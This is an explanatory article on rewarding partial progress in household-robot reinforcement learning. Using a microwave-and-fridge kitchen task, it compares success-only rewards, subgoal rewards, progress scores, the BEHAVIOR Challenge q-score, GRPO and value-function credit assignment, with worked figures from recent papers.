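# Rewarding partial progress in household robot tasks

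## What does it mean to reward partial progress in a household task?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards based on what happens, and changes its behaviour to get higher rewards more often. Researchers use this method to teach robots household tasks, often in simulated homes, where an agent can fail thousands of times without breaking anything. The tasks are long. Putting food away and heating some of it takes dozens of actions, and someone has to decide which of them, if any, to reward. The simplest rule is to reward the agent only for finishing the task. Rewarding partial progress means rewarding it for finishing a defined part of the task or for making measured progress towards completing it.

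### States, actions, returns and advantages

At every step of an attempt, the environment is in some *state*, which includes where the robot stands, which doors are open, and what the robot is holding. The agent picks an *action*, the state changes, and the environment returns a number called the *reward*, which is often zero. The agent picks actions using its *policy*, usually a neural network that gives each possible action a probability. An agent in a house rarely has access to the whole state, so in practice the policy works from camera observations and perhaps some memory of earlier ones.

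Training tries to raise the *return* G, which is the sum of the rewards in an attempt, with later rewards multiplied by a discount factor γ for each step of delay. It does so by way of the *advantage* A, which measures how much better an action did than expected. One line of notation covers both:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …  and  A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 200 steps adds only about 0.13 to the return. If γ is 1, it adds the full 1 no matter how late it arrives.

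*Multi²* (Park and Kwon, 2026) uses the right-hand formula to train language-model agents. Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. V(s) is the expected return from state s before the agent has chosen an action. Suppose the agent stands at a closed microwave with an apple in its gripper. Its policy opens the door a third of the time and otherwise turns away. Opening leads to an average return of 0.40 and turning away to 0.25, so V is 0.30. Opening then has an advantage of 0.40 − 0.30 = +0.10, turning away has −0.05, and training makes opening more likely. Once the agent opens the door every time, V has risen to 0.40 and the advantage of opening is zero, because the formula compares each action with the agent's current policy, which changes as the agent learns.

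This example gives the expected returns. A real agent has to estimate them from its attempts, and an attempt may contain two hundred actions and only one reward, at the end. The problem of working out which actions deserve credit or blame for the result is called *credit assignment*. Partial rewards are attractive because they come sooner after the actions that earned them.

### A kitchen task with three conditions

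A concrete task makes the choices easier to see. Sygkounas, Aregbede and colleagues (2026), in *MEMENTO*, use one set in AI2-THOR, a simulator with furnished kitchens. (They search for control programs written by a language model and do not train a neural network on it, but the task would suit either.) The agent has to put an apple in the microwave, turn the microwave on, and put the bread in the fridge. The simulator can check each of these conditions, or *goal predicates*, and success requires all of them at once:

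success = apple_in_microwave ∧ microwave_on ∧ bread_in_fridge

The agent has twelve kinds of action. It can step forward, turn, look up or down, open, close, pick up, place, switch on, switch off, or declare itself done. It views the kitchen from its own position, and it can act on an object only when the simulator lists that object as available from there. Sometimes it has to search for an object, such as an apple that may be inside the closed fridge. An attempt ends when the agent succeeds, declares itself done, or reaches 250 steps.

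In an attempt that goes fairly well, the agent finds the apple, opens the microwave, and puts the apple in at step 60. It finds the bread and puts it in the fridge at step 140. It then wanders until the step limit without turning the microwave on, so only two of the three predicates hold. How much reward should the attempt earn?

Suppose an agent places both foods correctly, meeting two of a task's three predicates (the conditions for success), but doesn't meet the third. A rule that rewards only success gives it zero, the same score as an agent that spent 250 steps facing a wall. A rule that gives each predicate an equal share gives it two thirds. The BEHAVIOR Challenge, a competition for simulated household robots, scores unfinished tasks by a fraction of this kind, called the q-score. Sygkounas and colleagues use a more elaborate evaluator, a program that grades attempts from 0 to 1 and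 guarantees minimum scores for certain milestones, including 0.72 for placing both foods.

The agent could also satisfy two of the three predicates by putting the apple in the microwave and turning it on, while leaving the bread on the counter. The equal-share rule gives this attempt the same score as the earlier one. The evaluator distinguishes the two because only one food is in its place here, which makes the guaranteed minimum 0.42.

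| How the kitchen ends up | Success only | Equal shares | Evaluator's minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing moved, but the agent has seen the microwave or the fridge | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Apple in the running microwave, bread on the counter | 0 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Apple in the microwave, which is off; bread in the fridge | 0 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| All three conditions hold | 1 | 1 | 0.98 |

### Choosing household actions and moving an arm

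In AI2-THOR, "open the fridge" is a single action. An agent that issues commands at this level is a planner, and today it is often a language model. *EmboMatrix* (Lei, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a training environment for such planners, with skills like "pickup", "open" and "toggle_on". For common interactions, its simulator skips the physics and places a plausible outcome directly in the scene.

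A policy that controls a robot arm chooses much smaller actions. In the other test domain of Sygkounas and colleagues, where an arm restacks four cubes, each action is seven numbers between −1 and 1. Three shift the gripper, three rotate it, and one opens or closes it. An attempt can last 12,000 steps, compared with 250 in the kitchen. For such a policy, "bread in the fridge" comes only after a very long sequence of small motions, and a reward given at that point may still come too late to teach it how to grasp a loaf.

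Many robots combine a planner with a policy that controls the arm. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) compared a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction directly into motor commands, with the same model working under a planner. Even a naively built planner often improved on the model alone, but on harder tasks it soon fell short and careful design mattered more. The comparison concerns architecture and doesn't settle how to assign rewards. In a combined system, someone has to decide whether a reward for putting the bread away should train the planner, the arm policy, or both.

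### Success-only rewards, subgoal rewards and progress scores

A *success-only reward* depends only on whether the whole task is complete. Many papers call it a sparse or outcome reward. The values need not be 0 and 1. In one version of the cube task, Sygkounas and colleagues give −1 at every step until the cubes match the target and 0 once they do. This is still success-only because every unfinished arrangement gets the same reward.

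A *subgoal reward* gives the agent credit for completing a defined part of the task, such as one third of a point when the bread enters the fridge. The definition must specify whether the agent can earn the reward again by taking the bread out and putting it back, among other details.

A *progress score* is a number from 0 to 1 that estimates how much of the task is done in a given state. It can register changes that complete no predicate. The kitchen evaluator has something close to one at its core, a weighted sum of eleven terms:

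- 0.06 for having seen the apple, and the same for the bread
- 0.10 for having seen the microwave, and the same for the fridge
- 0.08 for each food picked up and for each of the two doors opened
- 0.16 for each food in its proper place
- 0.04 for the microwave running

The evaluator then combines the best value reached during the attempt (35%) with the value at the end (65%), so an agent that undoes its own work keeps some of the credit. Further terms reward valid interactions and early progress, and penalise getting stuck. The exact weights have little significance, because a language model wrote the candidate evaluators and a majority vote over ten language-model judgements picked the winner.

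Park and Kwon use all three kinds of reward. ALFWorld, a simulator that presents household tasks as text, gives a reward of 1 for completing the full task and 0 otherwise. ScienceWorld, a text environment for science tasks, gives a progress reward between 0 and 1. Park and Kwon add their own subgoal reward for the part of their agent that carries out actions.

Turning a progress score into a reward requires choosing when to give it. Take the equal-share score and the attempt described above, without discounting. Giving the score once at the end yields a total of 0.67, as does rewarding each increase when it happens. Giving the current score at every step yields 100, from 80 steps at one third and 110 steps at two thirds. If the agent had turned the microwave on at step 160, the attempt would have ended there with a total of about 41. This last rule therefore gives the agent more reward for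 leaving the task unfinished, even though nothing is wrong with the score itself.

### Two meanings of "hierarchical reward"

Papers on long tasks often speak of a hierarchical reward, and they mean at least two different things by it.

Lei and colleagues use "hierarchy" to mean several tiers of reward that are added together and given to the same agent. The total is r_f + r_r + r_g, where r_f rewards output in the correct format, r_r adds β for each relevant object the agent interacts with, and r_g adds α for each goal predicate that holds at the end. In the kitchen, the relevant objects are the apple, the bread, the microwave and the fridge. The attempt with the microwave left off therefore receives r_f + 4β + 2α, and a complete one receives r_f + 4β + 3α. An agent that handles all four objects but satisfies no goal predicates still receives r_f + 4β. If r_f, α and β are all set to 1 for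 illustration, these totals are 7, 8 and 5. The formula has no separate bonus for satisfying every goal predicate, so how much a complete attempt's reward differs from a partial one's depends on α and β.

In other work, the agent itself has two levels, each with its own reward. The upper level chooses subgoals and the lower level chooses actions to achieve them. Kulkarni, Narasimhan and colleagues (2016) gave an early version with deep neural networks in *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their upper level learns from the environment's reward, while the lower level learns from an internal reward for reaching the current subgoal. In *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026) describe the lower level's reward as a pseudo-reward that measures progress towards the current subgoal. They also note that the options framework, another approach to two-level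 agents, has no separate reward for the lower level.

Suppose such an agent works in the kitchen with a task reward given only for success, and its lower level earns 1 for each food item it puts away on instruction. In the unfinished attempt, the lower level earns 2 and the upper level earns 0. The upper level, which decides what to do next, gets no partial credit even though the system includes a subgoal reward.

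An agent can use subgoals without being rewarded for reaching them. In *HiPER*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a language model to write down a subgoal, keep or switch it, and act on it, but they reward only the outcome. They compute separate advantages for the different decisions, all from the same return.

### Partial credit as value and as guidance

There are two quite different reasons to give the unfinished attempt more than zero, and they can recommend different agents.

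There are two reasons to reward partial progress in a household task. One is that a half-cleaned kitchen is better than an untouched one. Partial credit then expresses *value*, because the designer wants partial progress for its own sake, and an agent that cannot finish the task should still do as much of it as it can. The other reason is that an agent that never receives a reward has little to learn from. Partial credit then serves only as *guidance* towards full success, and the designer would be willing to drop it once the agent can do the task.

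Partial credit can rank policies differently from success rate. Suppose policy X puts both foods away in every attempt but never turns on the microwave, while policy Y completes the whole task in 60% of attempts and achieves nothing in the rest. If each of the three steps earns a third of the credit, X averages 0.67 and Y averages 0.60, so X ranks higher even though its success rate is zero. That ranking is correct if partial credit measures the value of a partly finished task, but wrong if the credit was only meant to guide the policy toward finishing it.

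The argument for rewarding the value of partial results is that household robots will often fall short, and a success rate doesn't distinguish a robot that forgot one switch from a robot that never moved. But it is hard to say what each part is worth. Bread in the fridge is useful whatever happens to the apple, while a cold apple in a microwave that is off is probably worth no more than an apple on the counter. Counting satisfied predicates assumes that each is worth the same and that their worth adds up, and neither assumption is safe even in a task this small.

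The same doubt applies to the evaluator's 0.72 and 0.42. As a measure of value, this ranking looks backwards, or at least debatable, because the attempt with the lower minimum produced a hot apple and the other produced no hot food. The ranking makes good sense as guidance, because an agent that has put both foods away has little left to do, while the other still has to fetch the bread and carry it to the fridge. Sygkounas and colleagues use the score as guidance, to select which candidate programs survive their search, and record the success rate separately, only for reporting.

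A small experiment by Kulkarni and colleagues used internal rewards only to guide learning. An agent moves along a row of six states, starting at the second. Moves to the right fail half of the time. The attempt ends when the agent reaches the first state, and the reward is 1 if it has visited the sixth state along the way and 0.01 if it has not. A standard learner without internal rewards learned to go straight to the first state, for a reward of 0.01. A two-level agent, which chose states to aim for and received internal rewards for reaching them, averaged about 0.13 over ten runs. Even a perfect policy would average only about 0.21, since most attempts to reach the sixth state fail. The 0.13 does not include the internal rewards, which affected only what the agent learned.

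Rewards added to guide an agent can change which policy gets the most reward. Potential-based shaping, a family of methods, rewards progress in a way that avoids this under certain conditions. Without such protection, training on equal shares could well end with policy X. If the shares reflect what the kitchen's owner wants, that is the right result, and an owner who dislikes it should change the shares. If the shares were only meant to guide the agent to full success, the training has failed, and an average of 0.67 is no evidence that the agent can do the task.

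## How do household simulators score unfinished work?

Every score in the kitchen example depends on a program checking whether the bread is in the fridge. In a real home, that would take a camera and some judgement. A simulator already stores the position of every object, the angle of every door and the setting of every switch, so it can check a goal predicate by looking up the relevant values.

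### Checking a goal predicate

The BEHAVIOR Challenge runs in OmniGibson, a simulator of furnished houses. Its organisers write each task's goal in a formal language, BDDL. According to the challenge's call for participation, a goal is a set of conditions on the states and locations of the target objects. In that style, the first two kitchen conditions would be `inside(apple, microwave)` and `toggled_on(microwave)`.

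The simulator runs a geometric test to check a spatial relation between two objects, and reads a stored value to check an object's state. Both checks return only true or false, so a loaf balanced on the edge of the fridge counts as either in or out.

The robot doesn't get these answers while it works. Under the BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Evaluation and Rules*, a policy may use colour and depth images, readings from the robot's own body, and the text of the goal, but not the simulator's record of where objects are. Teams can use that record freely during training.

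Partial credit of this kind is older than BEHAVIOR. ALFRED, a 2020 benchmark in which agents follow written instructions in AI2-THOR, introduced *goal-condition success*, the share of a task's goal conditions that hold at the end of an attempt. *When Robots Do the Chores* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of it for LongAct, a set of 300 long household tasks in the same simulator. Its checklist covers positions, doors, switches, slicing, cooking and filling with liquid. The score counts only objects that meet every requirement on their lists.

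In the kitchen task, each condition belongs to a different object, so counting objects and counting conditions give the same result. Suppose the apple also had to be sliced, and the agent did everything except slice it. It would have met three of four conditions (0.75) but met every condition for only two of three objects (0.67).

### The q-score

The BEHAVIOR Challenge counts conditions:

q = (goal predicates satisfied at the end of the attempt) / (all goal predicates)

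This is the equal-share rule, so the attempt that left the microwave off gets 2/3 again. When a goal allows more than one solution, the simulator scores the attempt against the solution it matches best, according to the BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard* for 2025. If the bread could go in either the fridge or a bread bin, the simulator would compute the fraction for each version of the goal and keep the higher one.

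The challenge averages q over the attempts at each task and then over tasks. If an agent completes the kitchen task in four attempts out of ten and omits the microwave switch in the other six, its q-score is (4 × 1 + 6 × 0.67) / 10 = 0.80, and its success rate is 40%.

The score depends only on the final state. An attempt ends as soon as all the predicates hold, so an agent can undo its progress only while the task is unfinished. If it puts the bread away at step 140 and takes it out again at step 240, it loses the credit for the bread. The kitchen evaluator of Sygkounas and colleagues would still give it some of that credit.

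### The 2025 and 2026 challenges

The first challenge, in 2025, had 50 tasks. The 2026 edition kept those and added 50 more, and the tasks now range from turning on a radio to cooking a meal. Teams received 200 human demonstrations of each task. An attempt may last 1.5 times as long as the average demonstration, down from twice as long in 2025. Demonstrations average about 352 seconds, so the typical limit is just under nine minutes of simulated time. A policy that exceeds its computing-time budget scores zero, regardless of what it has done in the house.

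Each team runs its policy once on ten public instances of every task, which differ in where the objects and the robot start. The organisers then run the top entries on hidden instances, and those results decide the final ranking. In its rule updates, the BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) also forbids teams to repeat attempts and submit the best ones. He, Ye and colleagues (2026), who placed second, measured the effect of such selection in *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K*. Their average q-score on the public instances was 0.613 and their success rate was 40.9%. Taking the best result for each instance from all their past evaluations raised these figures to 0.891 and 79.5%.

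*One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) describes the ninth-placed entry, from the team that won in 2025. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) gives results on the public instances for A²-MEAS, which combines a learned action model with a vision-language model that diagnoses failures. The organisers also tested an A²-MEAS entry on the hidden instances, where it came fourth.

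| Entry | Instances | q-score | Full success | Average q of unfinished attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 winner (50 tasks) | hidden | 0.260 | 12.4% | 0.16 |
| 2026 winner | hidden | 0.683 | 48.2% | 0.39 |
| 2026, second place | hidden | 0.615 | 41.2% | 0.35 |
| 2026, fourth place (A²-MEAS) | hidden | 0.498 | 32.0% | 0.26 |
| A²-MEAS | public | 0.641 | 45.4% | 0.34 |
| 2026, ninth place | public | 0.446 | 27.3% | 0.24 |

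The last column is calculated from the two before it. If s is the success rate and u is the average q of unfinished attempts, then the average q of all attempts is s + (1 − s)u. For A²-MEAS on the public instances, u = (0.641 − 0.454) / (1 − 0.454) = 0.34, so unfinished attempts satisfied about a third of their predicates on average.

A²-MEAS did much worse on the hidden instances than on the public ones. The second-place team, with slightly different configurations, scored about the same on both, so the hidden instances don't seem harder in general. The A²-MEAS team may have tuned its system to the public instances, or the version in the paper may differ from the one it submitted.

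Two entries with similar success rates can have quite different q-scores. On the hidden instances in 2025, the teams Comet and SimpleAI Robot completed 11.4% and 10.8% of attempts, but their q-scores were 0.251 and 0.159 because Comet's unfinished attempts got much further.

The two measures can also rank policies in opposite orders, as with policies X and Y in the kitchen. He and colleagues compared ways of executing the movements their model predicts. Running short stretches before querying the model again gave a q-score of 0.575 and a success rate of 35.9%. Running longer stretches, with the timing adjusted to the robot's speed limits, gave 0.557 and 36.3%, though the difference in success rate is too small to mean much.

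### Positive scores without a single success

The per-task results of He and colleagues come from three rounds of ten attempts. On chopping wood, their system scored 0.35 in every round. One attempt in the first round succeeded completely, so the other nine must have averaged about 0.28. No attempt succeeded in the other two rounds. On picking up toys, the system scored between 0.42 and 0.50 without completing the task once in thirty attempts.

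We can't tell from an average of 0.35 like this why the policy fails. It may lack one skill that the task always requires, in which case it will never succeed however often it tries. Or it may fail at a different point each time, and a little more reliability would produce some successes.

Some gap between partial and full success is expected, because a task is complete only when every goal is met. In the LongAct tests by Zhu and colleagues, an agent using GPT-5, a 2025 model, satisfied 59.0% of the checklist but completed only 16.0% of the tasks. The tasks have nine goals on average. If each of nine goals were met with probability 0.59, independently of the others, all nine would be met in fewer than 1% of attempts (0.59⁹ ≈ 0.009). The actual completion rate is much higher, so the failures must be concentrated in some of the attempts. People controlling the same simulated robot satisfied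 92.9% of the checklist but still completed only two thirds of the tasks.

### What the fraction leaves out

Predicates differ in difficulty, but each counts for an equal share of the score. The GPT-5 agent met 82.9% of goals for switching something on or off, 66.7% for moving an object, and 60.0% for slicing. With a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, the agent met 55.0% of switching goals and 27.4% of moving goals. A task with many switches in its goal will therefore tend to produce higher scores than one with many objects to carry, even if the agent is no closer to finishing it.

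The fraction also ignores the order of steps, which often determines whether the rest of a task is still possible. Larchenko and colleagues describe policies that skip a step and then face a closed fridge with both hands full. The robot may be holding exactly the right objects, but none of them is in the fridge yet. Order can also make the score fall on the way to success. An agent that starts the empty microwave immediately satisfies one of the three kitchen predicates. It then has to stop and open the microwave to put the apple in, which takes the score back to zero before it rises again.

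Predicates that are true from the start are another problem. The challenge's formula makes no deduction for them. Suppose the kitchen goal also required the fridge to be closed, and the fridge is closed when the attempt begins. A robot that never moves then scores 1/4. The attempt with the microwave left off scores 3/4, provided that the agent closed the fridge behind it. One remedy is to count only the change:

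(satisfied at the end − satisfied at the start) / (all predicates − satisfied at the start)

This gives 0 to the idle robot and (3 − 1) / (4 − 1) = 0.67 to the other. The score can also be negative. A robot that only opens the fridge gets −0.33.

How much free credit the challenge gives depends on each task's goal. The second-placed system scored zero in all thirty attempts at cleaning a trumpet, so that task gives no free credit, unless the robot's own actions cancelled it. When two policies attempt the same task, both get the same free credit, so it mostly doesn't distort the comparison. It matters more when someone takes a score of 0.25 to mean that the robot did a quarter of the work.

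Finally, the simulator gives no credit for a near miss, such as a camera that is almost attached to a tripod. In the three rounds of the second-placed entry, the q-score on the camera task was 0.1, 0.1 and 0, identical to the success rate. The q-score therefore measures only success on such tasks, although it gives partial credit elsewhere. Larchenko and colleagues had the same problem when they used a language model to help after their learned policy got stuck. On the camera task and another attachment task, making cabinet doors, the combined system scored 0 in all eight attempts, as did the policy alone. The score could not have shown whether the help brought the parts closer together.

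### A score for evaluation need not be a reward

Nothing so far requires an agent to learn from the q-score. The second- and ninth-placed teams trained their policies mainly to imitate human demonstrations, which involves no reward. Both also gave the policy an estimate of its current stage in the task. The second-placed team based its stages on equal slices of time, which need not match the task's real steps. After training, people used the q-score to compare versions and decide which version should handle which task.

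The challenge allows reinforcement learning, and a team could turn the predicates into a reward, much as Lei and colleagues do when they give α for each one. The team would then have to decide when to give the reward and whether an agent can earn the same credit twice, which an evaluation doesn't have to do. Some flaws that are minor on a leaderboard would also do more harm in training. If the goal includes a closed fridge, an agent that opens the fridge while exploring and then runs out of time scores less than one that stands still. Training on that score would discourage the agent from opening the fridge, which it needs to learn to do.

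### Practising with predicate feedback

Predicates can also help an agent improve without serving as a reward. For 14 of the 100 tasks, Larchenko and colleagues replaced their learned policy with GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model released in September 2026. Astra controlled the robot by writing short programs to inspect the scene, measure positions and send the robot one goal at a time, such as a gripper pose. Before the evaluation, it practised each task in a simulator, using only training instances.

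Each practice session was one long conversation. Astra received the instruction, the goal definition, the human demonstrations and its written lessons from practising other tasks. It listed the hard parts of the task and worked on them one at a time. Before each part, it saved the scene, then made an attempt and checked which goal conditions held. After several failures, it compared its own motion with a human's, restored the scene and tried something different. Once a part worked, it wrote down a recipe with exact commands and measurements. It then ran the whole task from a fresh start and wrote a procedure for later copies of itself.

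In the kitchen, Astra would save the scene with the apple in the gripper and the microwave open, try to place the apple, and check whether inside(apple, microwave) had become true. This avoids much of the credit assignment problem because, if the condition is still false, the mistake is in the last few actions, and Astra can return to the moment before them. The team didn't update the model's weights, so everything the model learned stayed in the conversation and its notes, which the team then froze. Each evaluation attempt started from a fresh copy, without saved scenes or goal feedback.

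On the 14 tasks, Astra's mean q-score was 0.639, against 0.108 for the learned policy. Averaged over 100 tasks, that difference adds about 0.07, which would raise the learned policy's overall score from 0.392 to about 0.47. The team's official score was lower, at 0.446, because only 106 of the 140 Astra attempts were ready in time.

The comparison doesn't show how Astra would do on the other 86 tasks. The team practised 27 tasks and chose 14 where the learned policy was weak and either Astra had done better in trials or the policy scored about zero anyway. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the predicate feedback, because Astra had demonstrations, saved scenes and motion tools that the team rebuilt several times. The best evidence that practice carried over is that, in the last two days, 8 of 17 first attempts on unfamiliar training instances succeeded using the notes alone.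 A typical attempt took 0.63 hours, about 17 times longer than real time, and cost tens of dollars in fees. Astra sometimes got stuck in a loop when a task looked complete but wasn't, which is the kind of mistake that goal feedback would have exposed.

In *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave similar feedback to a coding agent whose weights also stayed fixed. After each practice run on a BEHAVIOR task, a second model wrote a report with the partial score, the goal conditions the agent had missed, the likely causes and suggested code changes. After 128 practice episodes per task, the agent averaged a q-score of 0.465 on six tasks from the 2025 challenge, compared with 0.082 for that year's winner. An imitation-trained system from He and colleagues has since surpassed that winner, averaging about 0.54 on the same six tasks over its three rounds,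 with a shorter time limit. But it learned from 200 demonstrations of each task, while the coding agent saw only still images of a completed run and no recorded actions.

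## What can an agent learn when only full success is rewarded?

An agent rewarded only for full success has nothing to learn from in the kitchen task until an attempt meets all three conditions. This takes longer if the agent is less capable at the start, and the time grows quickly with the number of conditions.

Suppose an agent meets each of the three predicates independently with probability 0.2. An attempt then succeeds with probability 0.2³ = 0.008, so the agent needs 125 attempts on average for one success. Many training methods compare attempts in small groups, often of eight. The chance that a group of eight contains any success is 1 − 0.992⁸, or about 6%.

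Now let the reward be the share of predicates met. A group has identical scores if all eight attempts meet no predicates (0.512⁸ ≈ 0.0047) or all eight meet exactly one (0.384⁸ ≈ 0.0005). The other ways to tie are negligible, so about 99.5% of groups contain differing scores. The same calculation for weaker and stronger agents gives:

| Chance of meeting each predicate | Attempts that succeed | Groups with differing success-only rewards | Groups with differing predicate scores |
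|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.8% | 92.0% |
| 0.2 | 0.8% | 6.2% | 99.5% |
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 65.6% | 99.9% |
| 0.9 | 72.9% | 92.0% | 92.0% |

Partial credit makes a large difference to the weak agents but none to the strongest one, because when all eight of its attempts get the same score, they have nearly always all succeeded. Real predicates aren't independent. For example, an agent that can't open doors will fail with both foods, so full success can be more common than you would expect from multiplying the predicates' separate success rates. Differences in score can also be misleading, since an agent that starts the microwave while it is empty still gets a third of the full score.

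### Training on groups of attempts

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is a widely used method of this kind. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleVLA-RL*, use a version of it to train a vision-language-action model that controls robot arms, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. It works as follows:

1. The current policy attempts the task several times from the same starting state. It picks its actions at random according to their probabilities, so the attempts differ.
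2. Each attempt i receives a total reward Rᵢ.
3. The attempt's advantage is its distance from the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation: Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R).
4. Every action in the attempt gets this same advantage.
5. Training makes actions with positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change an action's probability too far in one update.

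If one attempt in eight succeeds, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The successful attempt gets an advantage of +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. If four succeed, each success gets +1 and each failure gets −1, so a success counts for more when it is rare.

If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, but programs usually add a small constant to it to avoid dividing by zero, so every advantage is zero. The policy then doesn't change, even if the agent put both foods away in one attempt and never left its corner in another. The same happens if all eight attempts succeed.

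Li, Zuo and colleagues discard such groups and keep sampling until every group in the batch has mixed results. This keeps the updates useful but doesn't make success more common. At a success rate of 0.8%, finding one usable group takes about 16 groups, or 129 attempts. With the kitchen's limit of 250 steps per attempt, that could mean 32,000 actions.

Step 4 is also crude because it gives every action in an attempt the same score. If the successful agent opened the wrong cupboard on its way to the fridge, that action gets +2.65. If an attempt failed only because the microwave was left off, every action in it gets −0.38, including putting the bread away. These errors tend to cancel over many groups of attempts, because useless detours turn up in failures as well as successes.

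In *Hybrid Advantage Shaping with Goal-Aware Attention for Per-Turn Credit Assignment*, a student project at Stanford, Li, Rodriguez and Leventis trained a small language model on ALFWorld's household tasks. It reached about 70% success with ordinary GRPO and 80% when half of each advantage came from a second network, which had learned to divide the final reward among the agent's turns. The environment rewarded only success in both cases, so the gain came from better credit assignment.

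### Carrying the final reward back

Discounting spreads a final reward over earlier steps, giving late actions more credit than early ones whether or not they mattered more. If the agent completes the kitchen task at step 160 and γ is 0.99, the return is 0.95 from step 155, 0.37 from step 60 and 0.20 from the start. Discounting also favours speed, since success at step 240 would give a return of only 0.09 from the start.

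A learned *value function* can do better. This is a network that predicts V(s), the expected return from each state. Training can then judge an action by how it changed the prediction:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Take γ = 1 and the agent that meets each predicate with probability 0.2. V is now the probability of finishing the task. It starts at 0.008, rises to 0.04 once the apple is in the microwave, and reaches 0.2 once the bread is in the fridge as well. Suppose the agent then turns the microwave on and collects the reward of 1. The three steps that met a predicate get these values of δ:

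- apple in the microwave: 0.04 − 0.008 = +0.032
- bread in the fridge: 0.2 − 0.04 = +0.16
- microwave on: 1 − 0.2 = +0.8

If the agent wanders until the step limit instead, V falls from 0.2 to 0, so the wandering gets a total of −0.2. The two placements keep their positive values, whereas GRPO would have penalised the placements along with the rest of the failed attempt. The value function therefore provides partial credit, even though it was learned from a success-only reward.

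The value network V can help assign credit to individual steps only after some successes. Until then every return is zero, the network correctly predicts zero everywhere, and every δ (the error in V's prediction at one step, judged by the reward and V's prediction at the next) is zero. After a few successes, the network learns that states just before the end are valuable, then that the states leading to those are valuable, and so on back towards the start. Many methods also add up the δs of later steps, multiplying the weight by γλ for each step further ahead. With the common settings γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, a δ fifty steps later has a weight of only 0.05, so credit over longer stretches depends on how accurate V is.

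*π∗0.6: a VLA That Learns From Experience* (2025) labels only the outcome of each attempt, yet this gives its value network a target for every step. The reward is −1 for every step, 0 at the end of a success, and a large negative number at the end of a failure. In a successful attempt, the target at each step is therefore minus the number of steps remaining. For example, in a kitchen attempt that succeeds at step 160, the target is −100 at step 60 and −20 at step 140.

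### The case for rewarding only success

A success-only reward directly measures whether the robot completed the task. Policy X from the first section, which never turns on the microwave, gets no reward, while policy Y is rewarded each time it completes the task. Nobody has to decide how much reward to give for each part of the task. Training and evaluation can use the same success check.

Rewarding only full success also leaves the robot free to choose its method. In one simulated task from Li, Zuo and colleagues, a robot has to move a can next to a pot. All the demonstrations it learned from show the robot grasping the can, moving it and putting it down. After training, the policy pushed the can into place instead. A reward for grasping would have discouraged this shortcut.

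Even a sensible refinement to the reward can lower an agent's success rate. *SimpleVLN* (2026) compares two rewards for agents that navigate buildings by following written instructions. Both give zero for failure. One gives 1 for every success, and the other gives less when the agent takes a longer route than necessary. The simpler reward led to higher success rates on two benchmarks, 70.1% against 68.9% and 71.0% against 67.7%. This is evidence against complicating the reward for success, but the comparison doesn't test partial credit, because failed attempts earned nothing under either reward.

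### Robots trained on success from a competent start

Yu, Huey and colleagues (2026) report the clearest recent result on physical robots in *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience*. For each of eight tasks using a robot arm with a multi-fingered hand, they trained a base policy to imitate 90 to 170 human demonstrations, then improved it by reinforcement learning in a simulated copy of the scene.

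The base policy turns random noise into a movement, and different noise gives different movements. Yu and colleagues kept this policy fixed and trained a small second network to choose the noise and add a slight correction. The robot therefore stays close to movements the base policy can already produce, and mostly learns which one to pick. During training, a value function received the exact positions of objects in the simulator, but the policy did not. This sped up learning and raised the final success rate in simulation.

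The rewards were almost purely for success, such as lifting a bottle to 25 centimetres or getting a ball into a cup. All eight tasks had small penalties for fast or jerky motion, and the plate-placing task also rewarded moving the arm back afterwards. All the tasks used the same training settings.

| Task on the real robot | Base policy | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp a bottle | 91.7% | 100% |
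| Grasp a cup | 46.7% | 100% |
| Pinch a cube | 30.0% | 100% |
| Screw in a light bulb | 50.0% | 100% |
| Put a plate in a dish rack | 50.0% | 90.0% |
| Pick up a credit card | 10.0% | 80.0% |
| Pour a ball into a cup | 11.1% | 88.9% |
| Push a ball into a goal | 13.3% | 60.0% |
| Average | 37.8% | 89.9% |

With 8 to 24 trials per task, the individual rates are rough, but the average gain is too large to be chance. The best competing method averaged 59.5%. Success rewards were enough here, but Yu and colleagues didn't test partial rewards, so whether they would have worked better is unknown. The tasks are also shorter than the kitchen task, and most have a single condition.

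Li, Zuo and colleagues also tested longer sequences. On LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated tabletop tasks, reinforcement learning raised average success from 91.0% to 99.1%. In a harder test, they gave the model only one demonstration of each task. Reinforcement learning then raised its success on LIBERO's ten long tasks from 17.3% to 91.7%. With imitation alone, the model reached 86.5% using fifty times as many demonstrations.

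Training also raised average success on twelve two-armed tasks in RoboTwin 2.0, another simulator, from 38.3% to 68.8%. The longest task, putting bottles in a dustbin, takes about 637 steps, and success on it rose from 42.2% to 60.9%. On four tasks with real arms, policies trained only in simulation improved from 17.5% to 38.5%. So success-only rewards can work for a long task, provided that the policy sometimes completes it.

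### Why the starting success rate matters

Li, Zuo and colleagues tested this condition directly on five RoboTwin tasks by varying the number of demonstrations the model imitated before reinforcement learning. The last column below shows an estimate of how many groups of eight would have mixed results at the initial success rate.

| Task | Demonstrations | Success before | Success after | Groups with mixed results |
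|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five tasks | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pick up two bottles | 100 | 1.2% | 4.3% | 9% |
| Move a can next to a pot | 100 | 9.4% | 51.6% | 55% |
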